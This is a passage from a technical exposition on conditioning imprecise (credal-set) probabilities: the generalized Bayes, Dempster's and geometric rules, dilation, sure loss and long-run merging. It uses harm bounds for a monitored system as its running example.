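The rationale for the generalized Bayes rule is that if one distribution in the set is correct but nobody knows which, the correct conditional probability must lie between the smallest and largest conditional probabilities in the set. The rule goes back at least to a 1967 paper by the statistician Arthur Dempster. Moral (2013) notes in *Calculating Uncertainty Intervals From Conditional Convex Sets of Probabilities* that Dempster's paper introduced two ways of conditioning. Walley later gave a second rationale, which is that the rule keeps the betting prices someone accepts after the evidence consistent with those they accepted before.

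Regular extension modifies the generalized Bayes rule to avoid dividing by zero. If some members of the credal set give the evidence B probability zero, it drops them and conditions the rest on B. When the lower probability L(B) is positive, no members are dropped and the two rules give the same result.

The other rule in the 1967 paper now carries Dempster's name. It divides one upper probability by another, and obtains the lower probability from the upper probability of the opposite event:

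U(A | B) = U(A and B) / U(B)

L(A | B) = 1 − U(not A | B)

Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the geometric rule in 1977. It treats lower probabilities as Dempster's rule treats upper ones:

L(A | B) = L(A and B) / L(B)

U(A | B) = 1 − L(not A | B)

Gong and Meng explain the contrast by what each rule counts as evidence for an event. Dempster's rule counts everything that does not contradict the event, while the geometric rule counts only what supports it.

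### Belief functions and 2-monotone capacities

Dempster's rule and the geometric rule were originally meant for belief functions, a special kind of lower probability. An ordinary distribution over a finite list of outcomes gives each outcome a share of the probability, but a belief function can also give a share, called a mass, to a set of outcomes. A mass of 1% on a set means 1% of the probability belongs somewhere in that set, but nobody knows where. The lower probability of an event is the total mass of the sets wholly inside it, and the upper probability is the total mass of the sets that overlap it.

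An ε-contamination set has this form, with a mass of 1 − ε spread over single outcomes in proportion to their reference probabilities and the remaining ε on the set of all outcomes, because the contamination could fall on any outcome.

Belief functions belong to a wider family, the 2-monotone capacities, whose lower probabilities satisfy

L(A or B) ≥ L(A) + L(B) − L(A and B)

for all events A and B. For a single distribution the two sides are equal. The inequality has no obvious meaning of its own, and Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, call it artificial from the standpoint of the general theory. Its value is practical. In a 2-monotone set, a single distribution attains both L(A and B) and L(B), and another attains both U(A and B) and U(B).

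Augustin and Schollmeyer use this property to put all the rules in a common form. Each rule applies Bayes' rule to some members of the credal set and keeps the extremes, and the rules differ only in which members they use:

| Rule | Distributions used |
|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | All of them |
| Regular extension | Those that give B a positive probability |
| Dempster's | Those that give B its highest probability, U(B) |
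| Geometric | Those that give B its lowest probability, L(B) |

Dempster's rule resembles maximum likelihood estimation because it keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability. The geometric rule instead keeps only the distributions that gave it the lowest probability.

If every member of the set gives B the same probability, its highest and lowest values, U(B) and L(B), are equal and no rule discards anything. For the same reason, the formulas give this result even for sets that are not 2-monotone. The monitor shows green with probability exactly 50%, so every rule divides a joint probability between 0 and 1% by 50%.

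For 2-monotone sets there is also a shortcut for the generalized Bayes rule. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, define conditional belief as the lower limit of a family of conditional probabilities and give a closed formula for it:

L(A | B) = L(A and B) / [L(A and B) + U(not A and B)]

U(A | B) = U(A and B) / [U(A and B) + L(not A and B)]

Outside this family, the shortcut can give a lower bound that is too low. Miranda and Montes (2013), in *Coherent updating of 2-monotone previsions*, consider all mixtures of two distributions on the outcomes a, b, c and d. One gives a and b probability 1/2 each, and the other gives each of the four outcomes probability 1/4. Every mixture makes a and b equally probable, so after learning "a or b", the probability of a is exactly 1/2. The shortcut gives a lower bound of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3, because it combines the smallest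 probability of a with the largest probability of b, and no mixture has both.

### The auditor example

The rules can disagree only when the probability of the evidence is itself uncertain. Suppose harm again has probability exactly 1%, and an auditor examines each run and names one of two subsystems, a or b, as needing more attention. In harmless runs the auditor names each equally often, so "no harm and a" and "no harm and b" each have probability 49.5%. Nobody knows how the auditor chooses in harmful runs.

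Let y be the probability of harm and a report of a together, which can be anything from 0 to 1%. The report itself then has probability 49.5% + y, which lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. By Bayes' rule,

p(harm | a) = y / (49.5% + y)

This runs from 0, when y = 0, to 1/50.5, or about 1.98%, when y = 1%. By symmetry, the interval after b is the same. The generalized Bayes rule therefore dilates the probability of harm from exactly 1% to the range 0 to 1.98% after either report, and the certificate at 1.25% fails.

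Dempster's rule gives an upper probability of

U(harm and a) / U(a) = 1% / 50.5% ≈ 1.98%

The lower probability of harm is 1 minus the upper probability of no harm, or 1 − 49.5/50.5 = 1/50.5. This equals the upper probability of harm, so the new probability of harm is exactly 1/50.5. Under the geometric rule, the lower probability of harm is 0 / 49.5% = 0. The lower probability of no harm is 49.5% / 49.5% = 1, so the upper probability of harm is also 0.

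These answers follow from the masses. The set {harm and a, harm and b} has a mass of 1%, while "no harm and a" and "no harm and b" each have 49.5%. When the auditor names a, Dempster's rule reduces each set to its overlap with a and drops any set that has none. The whole 1% moves onto "harm and a", and dividing by the remaining total of 50.5% gives 1.98%. The geometric rule keeps only sets that lie wholly inside a. It discards the 1% because that set also includes "harm and b", which leaves only "no harm and a" and gives a zero probability of harm.

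Whatever the auditor reports, the probability of harm nearly doubles under Dempster's rule and falls to zero under the geometric rule. A developer using the geometric rule could therefore reduce any harm bound of this kind to zero by hiring an auditor and ignoring the report.

### Why these answers are sure losses

When every possible result moves the whole interval to the same side of the earlier one, the rule incurs a sure loss. The name comes from betting. Suppose an operator trades tickets that pay $100 if harm occurs, at prices based on the current probability of harm. Before the report, the operator values a ticket at $1 and will sell one for $1.10. After either report, an operator who uses Dempster's rule values the ticket at $1.98 and will buy it back for $1.90. The operator then owes nothing on the ticket but has lost 80 cents, whether or not harm occurs.

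The same trick works in reverse on an operator who uses the geometric rule. The operator buys a ticket for 90 cents before the report and sells it for 10 cents afterwards, because a ticket that can never pay out is worthless.

Under the generalized Bayes rule, the operator who has sold a ticket for $1.10 would not buy one back at any positive price, because the lower probability of harm is zero. The operator who has bought one for 90 cents would not sell it for less than $1.98. Dilation makes the operator stop trading, but it does not guarantee a loss.

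Dempster's figure after a is right only if the auditor names a in every harmful run, and his figure after b is right only if the auditor names b in every such run, so the figures cannot both be right.

The three prisoners puzzle has the same structure. The guard has a free choice only if prisoner A is to live, just as the auditor's choice is unknown only in harmful runs. If the case with the free choice has prior probability π and the other two cases share the rest equally, the generalized Bayes rule gives that case an updated probability between 0 and 2π / (1 + π). The upper end is 1/2 when π = 1/3 and 1.98% when π = 1%. In the prisoners puzzle, where π = 1/3, Dempster's rule puts the probability that A lives at exactly 1/2 and the geometric rule puts it at exactly 0, whichever name the guard gives.

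Gong and Meng call Dempster's rule the optimist's answer here and the geometric rule the pessimist's. The labels swap when the event is a harm, because the geometric rule then gives the comforting figure. Gong and Meng also describe an "indifferentist", who assumes that the guard tosses a fair coin when he has a choice, and whose probability stays at 1/3. They point out that this assumption seems intuitive but is not supported by the model or the guard's answer.

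The wide interval can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose that after hearing "B", prisoner A may exchange fates with prisoner C. A's chance of living is between 0 and 1/2, and C's is between 1/2 and 1. The exchange therefore cannot lower A's chance of living, whatever the guard's habits, and A should accept it under all three rules. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant does better to switch doors.

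### What holds in general

Gong and Meng prove several theorems about the three main rules for 2-monotone sets. The generalized Bayes rule never incurs a sure loss and never contracts an interval. For either to happen, the upper bound would have to fall after every possible result, or the lower bound would have to rise after every possible result, and the averaging law rules out both. Gong and Meng's definition of contraction excludes borderline cases in which no result widens the interval but some leave it unchanged.

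The generalized Bayes rule also gives the widest intervals. Some distribution in the set attains U(A and B). It gives B a probability of at most U(B), so the conditional probability it gives A given B is at least U(A and B) / U(B), which is Dempster's upper bound. The generalized Bayes rule takes the largest conditional probability in the set, so its upper bound is at least as high. Similar arguments cover Dempster's lower bound and both ends of the geometric interval. So if either of the other two rules dilates an event, the generalized Bayes rule does too. It also dilates strictly if one of those two rules moves the interval up on every result and the other moves it down on every result, as in the auditor example.

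This caution prevents learning when the starting interval is vacuous, meaning that L(A) = 0 and U(A) = 1. Some distribution in the set then gives A probability zero, another gives it probability one, and no evidence changes either. As long as L(B) is positive, the generalized Bayes rule therefore leaves the interval at 0 to 1, however strong the evidence is. The geometric rule does the same, since L(A and B) and L(not A and B) are both zero. Dempster's rule can narrow a vacuous interval but can also incur a sure loss, so none of the three rules both avoids sure loss and learns from complete ignorance.

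In an example from Moral, this inability looks like a defect. One urn holds 999 red balls and 1 white ball, and another holds 1 red and 999 white. Someone picks an urn by an unknown procedure and draws a red ball. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the probability that the ball came from the mostly red urn still ranges from 0 to 1. Keeping only the distributions that gave red its highest probability raises that probability to 1, though the other urn could also have produced a red ball. Moral finds the full interval too weak and certainty too strong, so he proposes weighting each distribution by how well it predicted the evidence. One version of his method gives an interval from about 0.999 to 1.

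Gong and Meng's most surprising theorem concerns evidence with two possible results. If Dempster's rule dilates an event, the geometric rule contracts it, and if the geometric rule dilates it, Dempster's rule contracts it. The proof is short. Suppose that Dempster's rule strictly dilates A. After "not B", its lower bound for A falls, so its upper bound for "not A" rises:

U(not A and not B) > U(not A) × U(not B)

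For upper probabilities, the 2-monotone inequality runs the other way:

U(not A or not B) ≤ U(not A) + U(not B) − U(not A and not B)

The event "A and B" occurs exactly when "not A or not B" does not, so L(A and B) is 1 minus the left side. Combining the two inequalities gives

L(A and B) > [1 − U(not A)] × [1 − U(not B)] = L(A) × L(B)

Dividing by L(B) shows that the geometric rule's lower bound after B is larger than L(A). The same argument with A and "not A" exchanged shows that its upper bound after B is smaller than U(A). Exchanging B and "not B" shows that both inequalities also hold after "not B".

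### A poll with missing answers

Gong and Meng illustrate the theorem with an invented poll taken before the 2016 US presidential election. The poll has two questions, whether people will vote for Clinton or Trump and whether they identify more as Democrats or Republicans. Each of the four possible pairs of answers comes from 10% of respondents. Another 20% name only a candidate, split evenly between Clinton and Trump, and 20% name only a party, also split evenly. The remaining 20% answer neither question.

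Clinton's support lies between 30%, the share who named her, and 70%, the share who did not name Trump. Suppose we learn that a respondent is a Democrat. We know that 10% of respondents are Democrats for Clinton, and up to 50% could be Democrats for Trump. The generalized Bayes rule therefore gives a lower bound of 10 / (10 + 50), or about 17%, and by symmetry an upper bound of about 83%.

Dempster's rule considers the 70% of respondents who could be Democrats. Within this group, those definitely for Clinton make up 20% of all respondents and those who could be for her make up another 30%, which gives 20/70 to 50/70, or about 29% to 71%. The geometric rule considers only the 30% who said they were Democrats. One third of them named Clinton, one third named Trump and one third named nobody, which gives 33% to 67%. All these intervals are the same if the respondent is a Republican. The generalized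 Bayes rule and Dempster's rule dilate the original interval of 30% to 70%, and the geometric rule contracts it.

Whether a rule dilates or contracts the interval depends on how many answers are missing. If only 4% of people skip both questions, and each of the other eight answer patterns accounts for 12%, the interval for Clinton's support starts at 36–64%. Dempster's rule now contracts it to 37.5–62.5%, while the geometric rule dilates it to 33–67%. The generalized Bayes rule still dilates it, to about 23–77%.

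The table compares the rules on the examples so far. The coin flip comes from the contamination example, with a reference probability of harm of 1% and ε = 0.001.

| Evidence | Before | Generalized Bayes | Dempster's | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor colour | 1% | 0 to 2% | 0 to 2% | 0 to 2% |
| Auditor's report | 1% | 0 to 1.98% | 1.98% | 0 |
| Irrelevant coin flip | 0.999% to 1.099% | 0.998% to 1.198% | 0.998% to 1.198% | 1% |
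| Party, in the poll | 30% to 70% | 17% to 83% | 29% to 71% | 33% to 67% |

Dempster's rule gives the same harm bound as the generalized Bayes rule in all three safety examples, so using it would not prevent the loss of any certificate. The geometric rule gives a smaller harm bound in the auditor and coin examples, but only because it discards the uncertain mass. After one coin flip, it removes the entire allowance for contamination and leaves the reference probability of 1%, even though the flip gives the engineers no evidence about whether that reference is right.

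Dempster's rule and the geometric rule both dilate in the monitor row. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the monitor's credal set is not 2-monotone. The lower probabilities of harm and green add up to 51%, so 2-monotonicity would require the lower probabilities of "harm or green" and "harm and green" to add up to at least 51%. They add up to only 50%, because "harm or green" has probability 50% if every harmful run shows green, and "harm and green" has probability zero if none does.

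No 2-monotone set can dilate on a two-result partition whose probabilities are exact. All the rules agree in that case, so if one dilated, they all would, but by the theorem Dempster's rule and the geometric rule cannot both dilate. The most basic kind of dilation, where both totals are known and only the dependence is unknown, therefore occurs only in sets that the theorems don't cover, and the choice among these rules doesn't affect it.

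### Evidence that might have had probability zero

Sometimes the lower probability of the evidence is zero but its upper probability is not. For example, suppose a new system has a fault code that engineers have never seen in operation. They know that it appears in at most 10% of runs, but it may never appear. They also know from the design that, if it can appear, the probability of harm given the code is at most 5%. Then the code appears, and the engineers need a new bound on the probability of harm.

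Regular extension drops the distributions in which the code is impossible and gives 0 to 5%. Natural extension is more cautious. It uses the generalized Bayes rule when L(B) is positive, but when L(B) is zero, as it is here, it gives 0 to 100%, which represents complete ignorance.

We cannot use betting consistency to choose between the two rules. *Updating coherent previsions on finite spaces* (Miranda, 2008) shows that when there are finitely many outcomes and the evidence has a positive upper probability, natural extension gives the least informative update consistent with the original bounds and regular extension gives the most informative. For the fault code, any harm bound from 5% to 100% is therefore consistent with what the engineers accepted beforehand. With infinitely many outcomes, even regular extension can be inconsistent with the original bounds.

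Updating by natural extension can discard even information that rules out an outcome. In an example from Miranda and Montes, the outcome is known to be b or c, and the new evidence is that it is a or b. Under regular extension, the outcome must be b. Natural extension gives b a lower probability of zero, because the evidence might have had probability zero, and so it leaves a open as a possibility.

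For 2-monotone sets, though, regular extension is usually no more informative. When the evidence has lower probability zero and positive upper probability, Miranda and Montes prove that the two procedures agree if and only if every outcome compatible with the evidence has a positive upper probability. Both then give 0 to 100% for any harm that the evidence leaves possible but not certain. The 5% in the fault-code example remains only because the engineers have direct knowledge of harm given the code, which a 2-monotone set cannot represent.

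The bound from either procedure can also jump after a tiny change in the credal set. If the engineers learn that the code appears in at least one run in a billion, the bound from natural extension drops from 100% to 5%. The bound from regular extension jumps from 5% to 100% if the engineers allow for a slight error in the 5% limit. Suppose the probability of harm and the code together is at most one in a billion more than 5% of the code's probability. The set then includes a distribution in which the code appears in one run in a billion and every one of those runs is harmful.

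The jump occurs because a conditional probability is a ratio, and when the denominator is nearly zero, a tiny amount of extra probability can change the ratio completely. Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, regards this as a serious problem for practical models and gives an example with ten trials, in which seven of the first nine are reported as successes. In a standard model with a set of prior distributions, regular extension gives success on the tenth trial a lower probability of 0.7 if the reports are always correct. If each report has any positive probability of being wrong, the lower probability falls to zero. This happens because the set includes priors under which success is almost impossible, and under those priors all seven reported successes can now be attributed to reporting errors.

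Cattaneo's remedy is to discard distributions that predicted the evidence very badly. The α-cut rule keeps only those with

p(B) ≥ α × U(B)

for some chosen α between 0 and 1, and then conditions them as usual. In his example, with α = 0.01, the lower probability of success is about 0.701 when reports are always correct and 0.704 when they are wrong 1% of the time. For the fault code, with α = 0.1, the rule drops distributions in which the code appears in fewer than 1% of runs. The extra one in a billion then raises the harm bound from 5% to only 5.00001%.

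As α approaches zero, the α-cut rule approaches regular extension. For belief functions on a finite list of outcomes, it approaches Dempster's rule as α approaches one. Cattaneo acknowledges two drawbacks: the rule is not always consistent with the original bounds in the betting sense, and when data arrive in stages, their order can affect the result. The rule also does little to prevent ordinary dilation. In the auditor example, every distribution gives a report of a at least 98% of the highest probability that any distribution gives it. The α-cut rule therefore keeps every distribution, and the interval remains 0 to 1.98%, unless α is above 0.98.

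### What the interval means and how the evidence arrived

The choice between rules depends partly on what the interval is meant to express, and Gong and Meng distinguish two readings. If the interval estimates a true probability, dilation is troubling because people expect data to sharpen an estimate, but a sure loss may be acceptable because valid estimates need not overlap. If the ends of the interval are prices for bets, a sure loss is unacceptable, while dilation only leads the bettor to decline some bets.

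A harm bound, unlike an estimate or a price, should hold whichever distribution in the set is correct, so the generalized Bayes rule is the right one to use, with regular extension when some distributions give the evidence zero probability. A rule that discards distributions can discard the correct one. In the auditor example, the geometric rule gives a bound of zero after the auditor reports *a*, which is wrong if the auditor reports *a* in even one harmful run.

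Some users of belief functions reject the reading of them as probability bounds. Augustin and Schollmeyer quote Glenn Shafer, who developed Dempster's ideas into a theory of evidence, as writing that a "probability-bound interpretation is incompatible with Dempster's rule for combining belief functions." On his view, a belief function measures the support that evidence provides, and its values are not limits on an unknown probability. Someone who accepts this can consistently use Dempster's rule but cannot present the result as a bound on the probability of harm.

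People who agree about what the interval means may still disagree about what they have learned. Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. The world's greatest boxer is about to fight the world's greatest wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win, so the boxer's chance of winning could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

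Dempster's rule gives the boxer a chance of exactly 1/2 and leaves the coin at 1/2. It would give the same answers if the witness had reported the opposite match, so either report contracts the boxer's interval from [0, 1] to a single point. Regular extension leaves the boxer's interval at [0, 1] and dilates the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the same interval. The geometric rule gives no answer, because the report has lower probability zero.

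Gong and Meng observe that the witness could have meant two things. He may only have seen both events and noticed that the results matched. In that case, the coin gives no information about who is the better fighter, and if the boxer is sure to win, a match means the coin must have landed heads. Regular extension fits this reading. Alternatively, the witness may know that the coin somehow determines who wins the fight. The boxer then has the same 50% chance of winning as the coin has of landing heads, and Dempster's answer is reasonable.

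Moral gives the example of an urn that holds 10 red balls, 10 white balls and 20 that may each be red or black. Someone draws one ball at random and reports that it is not black. The generalized Bayes rule puts the probability that it is red between 1/2, if the 20 balls are all black, and 3/4, if they are all red. Dempster's rule gives exactly 3/4, which would also be the answer if the report were that the urn contains no black balls. Moral objects that a report about one ball is weaker than a report about the whole urn, and that a good rule should distinguish them.

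In their comment on Gong and Meng's paper, Augustin and Schollmeyer describe this as the difference between focusing and revision. Focusing applies general knowledge to a particular case without changing that knowledge, as the generalized Bayes rule does. Revision changes the general knowledge. Dempster's rule and the geometric rule are strong forms of revision, since each keeps only the distributions at one extreme of p(B). Cattaneo's α-cut is a softer form, and Augustin and Schollmeyer add a counterpart that starts from the geometric rule. Gong and Meng say that the generalized Bayes rule overfits because it picks a different distribution for each bound. Augustin and Schollmeyer direct the same criticism at the two strong revision rules, because each fits the whole credal set to a single value of p(B).

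For a certificate, focusing applies to questions about a particular run, such as how to update on a green light or an auditor's report, while revision applies to questions about the system, such as how to update on the discovery that the monitor shares a circuit with the component that fails. Engineers can usually make that revision explicitly, by removing the distributions that the discovery rules out, and then apply the generalized Bayes rule to the rest.

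Gong and Meng also take up Shafer's point that conditioning needs a protocol, a statement of what someone could have learned as well as what they did learn. In the auditor example, the dilation comes entirely from the missing protocol. If the auditor's instructions are to toss a fair coin whenever a run is harmful, the probability of harm stays at exactly 1% after either report. If they are to name a in every harmful run, the probability becomes 1.98% after a and zero after b. Either instruction removes the imprecision, but the certificate at 1.25% holds after both reports only under the coin toss.

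## Does a dilated bound narrow again as data accumulate?

The dilation that one reading causes might be temporary, because a system in operation keeps producing readings. People who start with different probabilities often come to agree as they see more of the same data, and the distributions in a credal set can converge in the same way. But some credal sets keep widening for as long as data arrive. The outcome depends on whether the imprecision is in the joint distribution of harm and data, in the monitor's response to harm, or in the prior.

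### Contamination of the joint distribution

Take the ε-contamination set used earlier, with a reference probability of harm of 1% and ε = 0.001. The evidence is now a sequence of n fair coin flips that have nothing to do with harm under the reference distribution. Any particular sequence has reference probability 2⁻ⁿ, and putting this into the earlier formulas for contamination gives the following bounds:

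| Flips seen | Lower probability of harm | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999% | 1.10% |
| 1 | 0.998% | 1.20% |
| 2 | 0.996% | 1.39% |
| 5 | 0.97% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.49% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

The figures are the same for every sequence of a given length, so the flips dilate the probability of harm at every stage. A certificate at 1.25% still holds after one flip but fails after the second. The bound passes 50% at about ten flips because a sequence of ten has a reference probability of roughly 0.001, the same as ε. The contamination could then account for half the probability of the sequence the engineers have seen, and all of that half could belong to harmful runs.

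Much of the widening comes from recording the exact sequence of flips. If the engineers record only the number of heads, and five of the ten flips land heads, the result has a reference probability of about 25% and the harm bound is 1.40% instead of 51%. But ten heads would still give 51%, because only one sequence produces that count.

The harm bound can rise even when the data are useful. Suppose the monitor shows green in 20% of harmful runs and 50% of harmless ones, with independent readings within a run. Five greens in a row are then strong evidence of safety, and they cut the probability of harm under the reference distribution from 1% to about 0.01%. But the harm bound rises from 1.10% to 3.1%, because five greens occur with a probability of only about 3% under the reference distribution, and the contamination could consist entirely of harmful runs that show five greens.

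If the same contamination applies only to the prior probability of harm, and the monitor's behaviour is known exactly, the harm bound again starts at 1.10%. Irrelevant flips do not change it, and five green readings reduce it to 0.011%. Both models have the same ε and give the same bounds on harm before any data arrive, but the five green readings nearly triple the upper bound in the earlier model and divide it by almost a hundred in this one.

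### A monitor that may or may not change

Contaminating the joint distribution allows for almost any error. A more restricted model fixes the prior at 1% and treats only the monitor as uncertain. As in the earlier likelihood example, the monitor shows green in exactly 50% of readings from harmless runs and in somewhere between 40% and 60% of readings from harmful ones. During a single run, it gives ten readings, five green and five red.

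The meaning of "somewhere between 40% and 60%" now matters. It may refer to one fixed but unknown rate, θ, that applies to all ten readings. The likelihood ratio for harm is then

(θ / 0.5)⁵ × ((1 − θ) / 0.5)⁵ = [4θ(1 − θ)]⁵

This equals 1 when θ is 0.5 and about 0.82 when θ is 0.4 or 0.6. The probability of harm therefore lies between 0.82% and 1%, and the harm bound has not changed.

Alternatively, the rate may change from one reading to the next, anywhere within the same range. The upper bound on the probability of harm then comes from using a rate of 0.6 for every green reading and 0.4 for every red one. Each reading multiplies the odds of harm by 1.2, so ten readings multiply them by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. The upper bound rises to 5.9%, while the lower bound falls to 0.11%. The order and colours of the readings make no difference, since either colour is evidence of harm at some permitted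 rate.

| Greens in ten readings | Harm bound, fixed rate | Harm bound, changing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00% | 5.9% |
| 6 or 4 | 1.22% | 5.9% |
| 7 or 3 | 1.82% | 5.9% |
| 8 or 2 | 2.70% | 5.9% |
| 10 or 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% |

If the rate is fixed, the bound rises much only after a lopsided sequence, because any rate that makes green evidence of harm also makes red evidence against it. In a harmless run, about two-thirds of ten-reading sequences contain four, five or six greens, and a certificate at 1.25% holds after any of these. If the rate can change, the certificate doesn't hold after any ten-reading sequence.

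Whether the rate may change can matter even when no single reading dilates the bound. The earlier monitor that showed green in 60% to 90% of harmful runs avoided dilation because green was definitely the warning sign. After five greens and five reds, a fixed rate in this range gives an upper bound of 0.82% on the probability of harm. If the rate may change between readings, each green can multiply the odds of harm by as much as 1.8 and each red by as much as 0.8. The ten readings together can again multiply the odds by 6.2, so the bound is 5.9%. Each red lowers the odds under every permitted rate, but it may lower them too little to offset the largest increase from a green.

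Suppose the rate lies between a and b, both above 0.5, and a harmless run shows green half the time. As readings accumulate in a harmless run, the upper bound on the probability of harm tends to zero if b(1 − a) is less than 1/4 and to 100% if it is greater than 1/4. If a = 0.6, b must be below 0.625 for the bound to tend to zero. If a = 0.7, b must be below about 0.83.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider built a theory of learning around the same distinction in *Learning Under Ambiguity* (2007). Their decision-maker has a set of priors over a fixed parameter and a set of likelihoods, any of which may govern the next observation. The decision-maker can learn about the parameter from data, but cannot learn which likelihood will apply next, so some imprecision may remain forever. Epstein and Schneider also let the decision-maker discard explanations that fit the data much worse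 than the best one, much as Cattaneo's α-cut discards distributions. That would not lower the bound of 5.9%, because the rates that make harm most probable also fit the ten readings best, so the decision-maker would never discard them.

Engineers who choose the fixed-rate model are therefore assuming that the monitor behaves the same way from one reading to the next. Sensor drift, a software update or a change in the kind of run could make this false.

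### Imprecise priors and conflict with the data

Imprecision in the prior is the easiest kind for data to remove, although the interval may widen first. Suppose that engineers run repeated trials with a constant but unknown probability of harm, and want a bound for the next trial. They describe what they know with beta distributions, a standard family of priors for an unknown rate. A beta prior with mean m and strength s has the same effect as s earlier trials, of which a fraction m ended in harm. After k harmful results in n new trials, the probability of harm on the next one is

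(s × m + k) / (s + n)

The engineers think the mean is between 1% and 2%, but they don't know how much weight their experience deserves, so they allow any prior strength from 10 to 1,000. Before the trials, the interval is 1% to 2%. They then run 100 trials without harm. The strongest prior with the highest mean gives 20/1,100, or 1.82%, and the weakest prior with the lowest mean gives 0.1/110, or 0.09%. The interval is now 0.09% to 1.82%, so it has widened from 1 percentage point to 1.73.

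This is not dilation, because the new interval leaves out everything between 1.82% and 2%. Other results of the same 100 trials would also have narrowed the interval:

| Harmful results in 100 trials | Interval for the next trial | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% to 1.82% | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1.00% to 1.91% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.09% to 2.00% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.36% to 4.73% | 3.36 |

If the trials produce one or two harmful results, as the engineers expected, the interval shrinks. If they produce none or five, which is further from what the engineers expected, weak priors move most of the way to the observed rate while strong priors hardly move, so the gap between them grows. Statisticians call such a mismatch between priors and results prior-data conflict, and the extra width is a useful warning of it. If the engineers had fixed the strength at 100, the width would have fallen from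 1 point to half a point whatever happened in the trials, so it would not have revealed the conflict after five harmful results.

The interval's width peaks after about 65 harmless trials, returns to its starting value after about 980, and then tends to zero. Width alone is a poor guide to whether the evidence has made the system look safer, because a certificate depends only on the interval's upper end. The upper end falls with every harmless trial and drops below 1.25% after 601 trials without harm. The interval is then 0.02% to 1.25%, still wider than the one the engineers started with, but a certificate that used to fail now holds.

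### When opinions merge

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 explains why the beta priors come together. Two people who update by Bayes' rule on the same growing body of data will almost certainly end up agreeing, provided that neither initially rules out anything the other considers possible. More exactly, P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. When this holds, P gives probability 1 to the two sets of predictions merging in the limit, meaning that the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event, goes to zero.

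In 1990, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld extended the result to credal sets. They showed, according to Stewart and Nielsen's *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, that merging occurs throughout a closed, convex set if its members are all absolutely continuous with respect to one another and the set has finitely many extreme points (members that are not mixtures of other members). Before that paper, Stewart and Nielsen had shown that this still holds for Jeffrey conditioning, which updates on evidence that changes the probabilities of the possible results without making any of them certain.

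The beta example meets these conditions with little adjustment. Its bounds always come from one of four priors, which combine the lowest or highest mean with the lowest or highest strength, so mixtures of these four give the same intervals as the whole family. Each of the four gives positive probability to every range of harm rates, so they are mutually absolutely continuous.

The fixed-rate monitor does not meet them. A distribution with a rate of exactly 0.4 gives positive probability to a harmful run in which 40% of an endless series of readings are green, but one with a rate of exactly 0.6 gives that event zero probability. Under the member of the set with a rate of 0.5, every reading is irrelevant, so the harm bound for a harmless run can never fall below 1%, however many readings arrive.

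Spreading the probability over the range would change this. Suppose the rate in harmful runs has a uniform distribution between 0.4 and 0.6. After 500 greens and 500 reds, the probability of harm falls from 1% to about 0.2%. A set of a few smooth distributions over the range, each giving some probability to every part of it, would merge as data accumulate. But the engineers would then be assuming more than the range, since they would no longer give full weight to the possibility that the rate is exactly 0.5.

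Contamination of the joint distribution violates the conditions more severely. The contaminating part can put all its probability on a single infinite sequence of flips, to which the reference distribution gives probability zero. For infinite sequences, the contamination set also has too many extreme points for the extended theorem to apply.

Even when the distributions do not rule out each other's possibilities, opinions merge only on questions that an unlimited supply of the data would settle. If one engineer puts the probability of harm at 0.5%, another puts it at 1.5%, and both regard a coin as irrelevant, a million flips will change neither figure. Stewart and Nielsen point out that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem also sets no limit on how long merging takes, so people may come close to agreement only in the very long run. They also report that under slightly weaker assumptions consensus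 is no longer guaranteed, and with probability 1 two people either reach it or end up in total disagreement.

### Dilation that grows with the sample

Dilation can also persist as the amount of data grows without limit, even when the data are informative and the model of how they arise is exact. In *Divisive Conditioning*, Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied this in robust Bayesian models, which repeat a Bayesian analysis over a set of priors, and characterized the rate at which it happens. An ordinary confidence interval is enough to show the effect.

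Suppose engineers take n independent measurements of a fixed quantity, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and report the average plus or minus 1.96/√n. Before they measure, this interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, whatever that value is, so the probability that it will be correct is exactly 95% under every prior. Now let the prior be a standard normal distribution with 10% contamination, and suppose the measured average is zero, the centre of the reference prior.

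| Measurements | Probability that the interval is correct |
|---|---|
| Before any | 95% |
| 100 | 82% to 98% |
| 10,000 | 36% to 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5% to 99.96% |

An average further from zero would give an even lower bottom end. More data make things worse because the interval shrinks as the sample grows, and the contamination can be placed just outside it at any sample size. A worst-case contaminating distribution puts its 10% there, where the likelihood of the data is still about 15% of its peak. The reference prior spreads its probability over a wide region, most of which fits the data less well as measurements accumulate. The concentrated 10% therefore gains weight relative to the reference prior in proportion to √n, and the lower probability eventually falls in proportion to 1/√n.

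The remedy is to let the interval shrink a little more slowly. If its half-width is √(2 ln n / n), the likelihood at the edge falls fast enough to cancel the contamination's growing advantage. For 10,000 measurements, this widens the interval from ±0.020 to ±0.043 and raises the lower probability from 36% to 99.9%.

The bound can narrow as data accumulate if the event does not depend on the sample. If the true value is 0 and harm occurs only when the value is above 0.5, the harm bound tends to zero under the same contaminated prior, because even a contaminating distribution with its whole 10% just above 0.5 fits the data exponentially worse as n grows. A safety case with a fixed limit can therefore tolerate prior contamination that would invalidate one whose limits tighten with each new batch of measurements.

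### Dilation and distention

Stewart and Nielsen object to presenting dilation as the opposite of merging, as Herron and colleagues and other writers on dilation have often done, because the two involve different measures. Dilation concerns the range of probabilities for one event, while merging concerns the total variation distance, which covers all events at once. Stewart and Nielsen define the *diameter* of a credal set as the largest total variation distance between any two of its members, or the limit of such distances if no pair attains it. A partition *distends* the set if every result of the partition increases the diameter.

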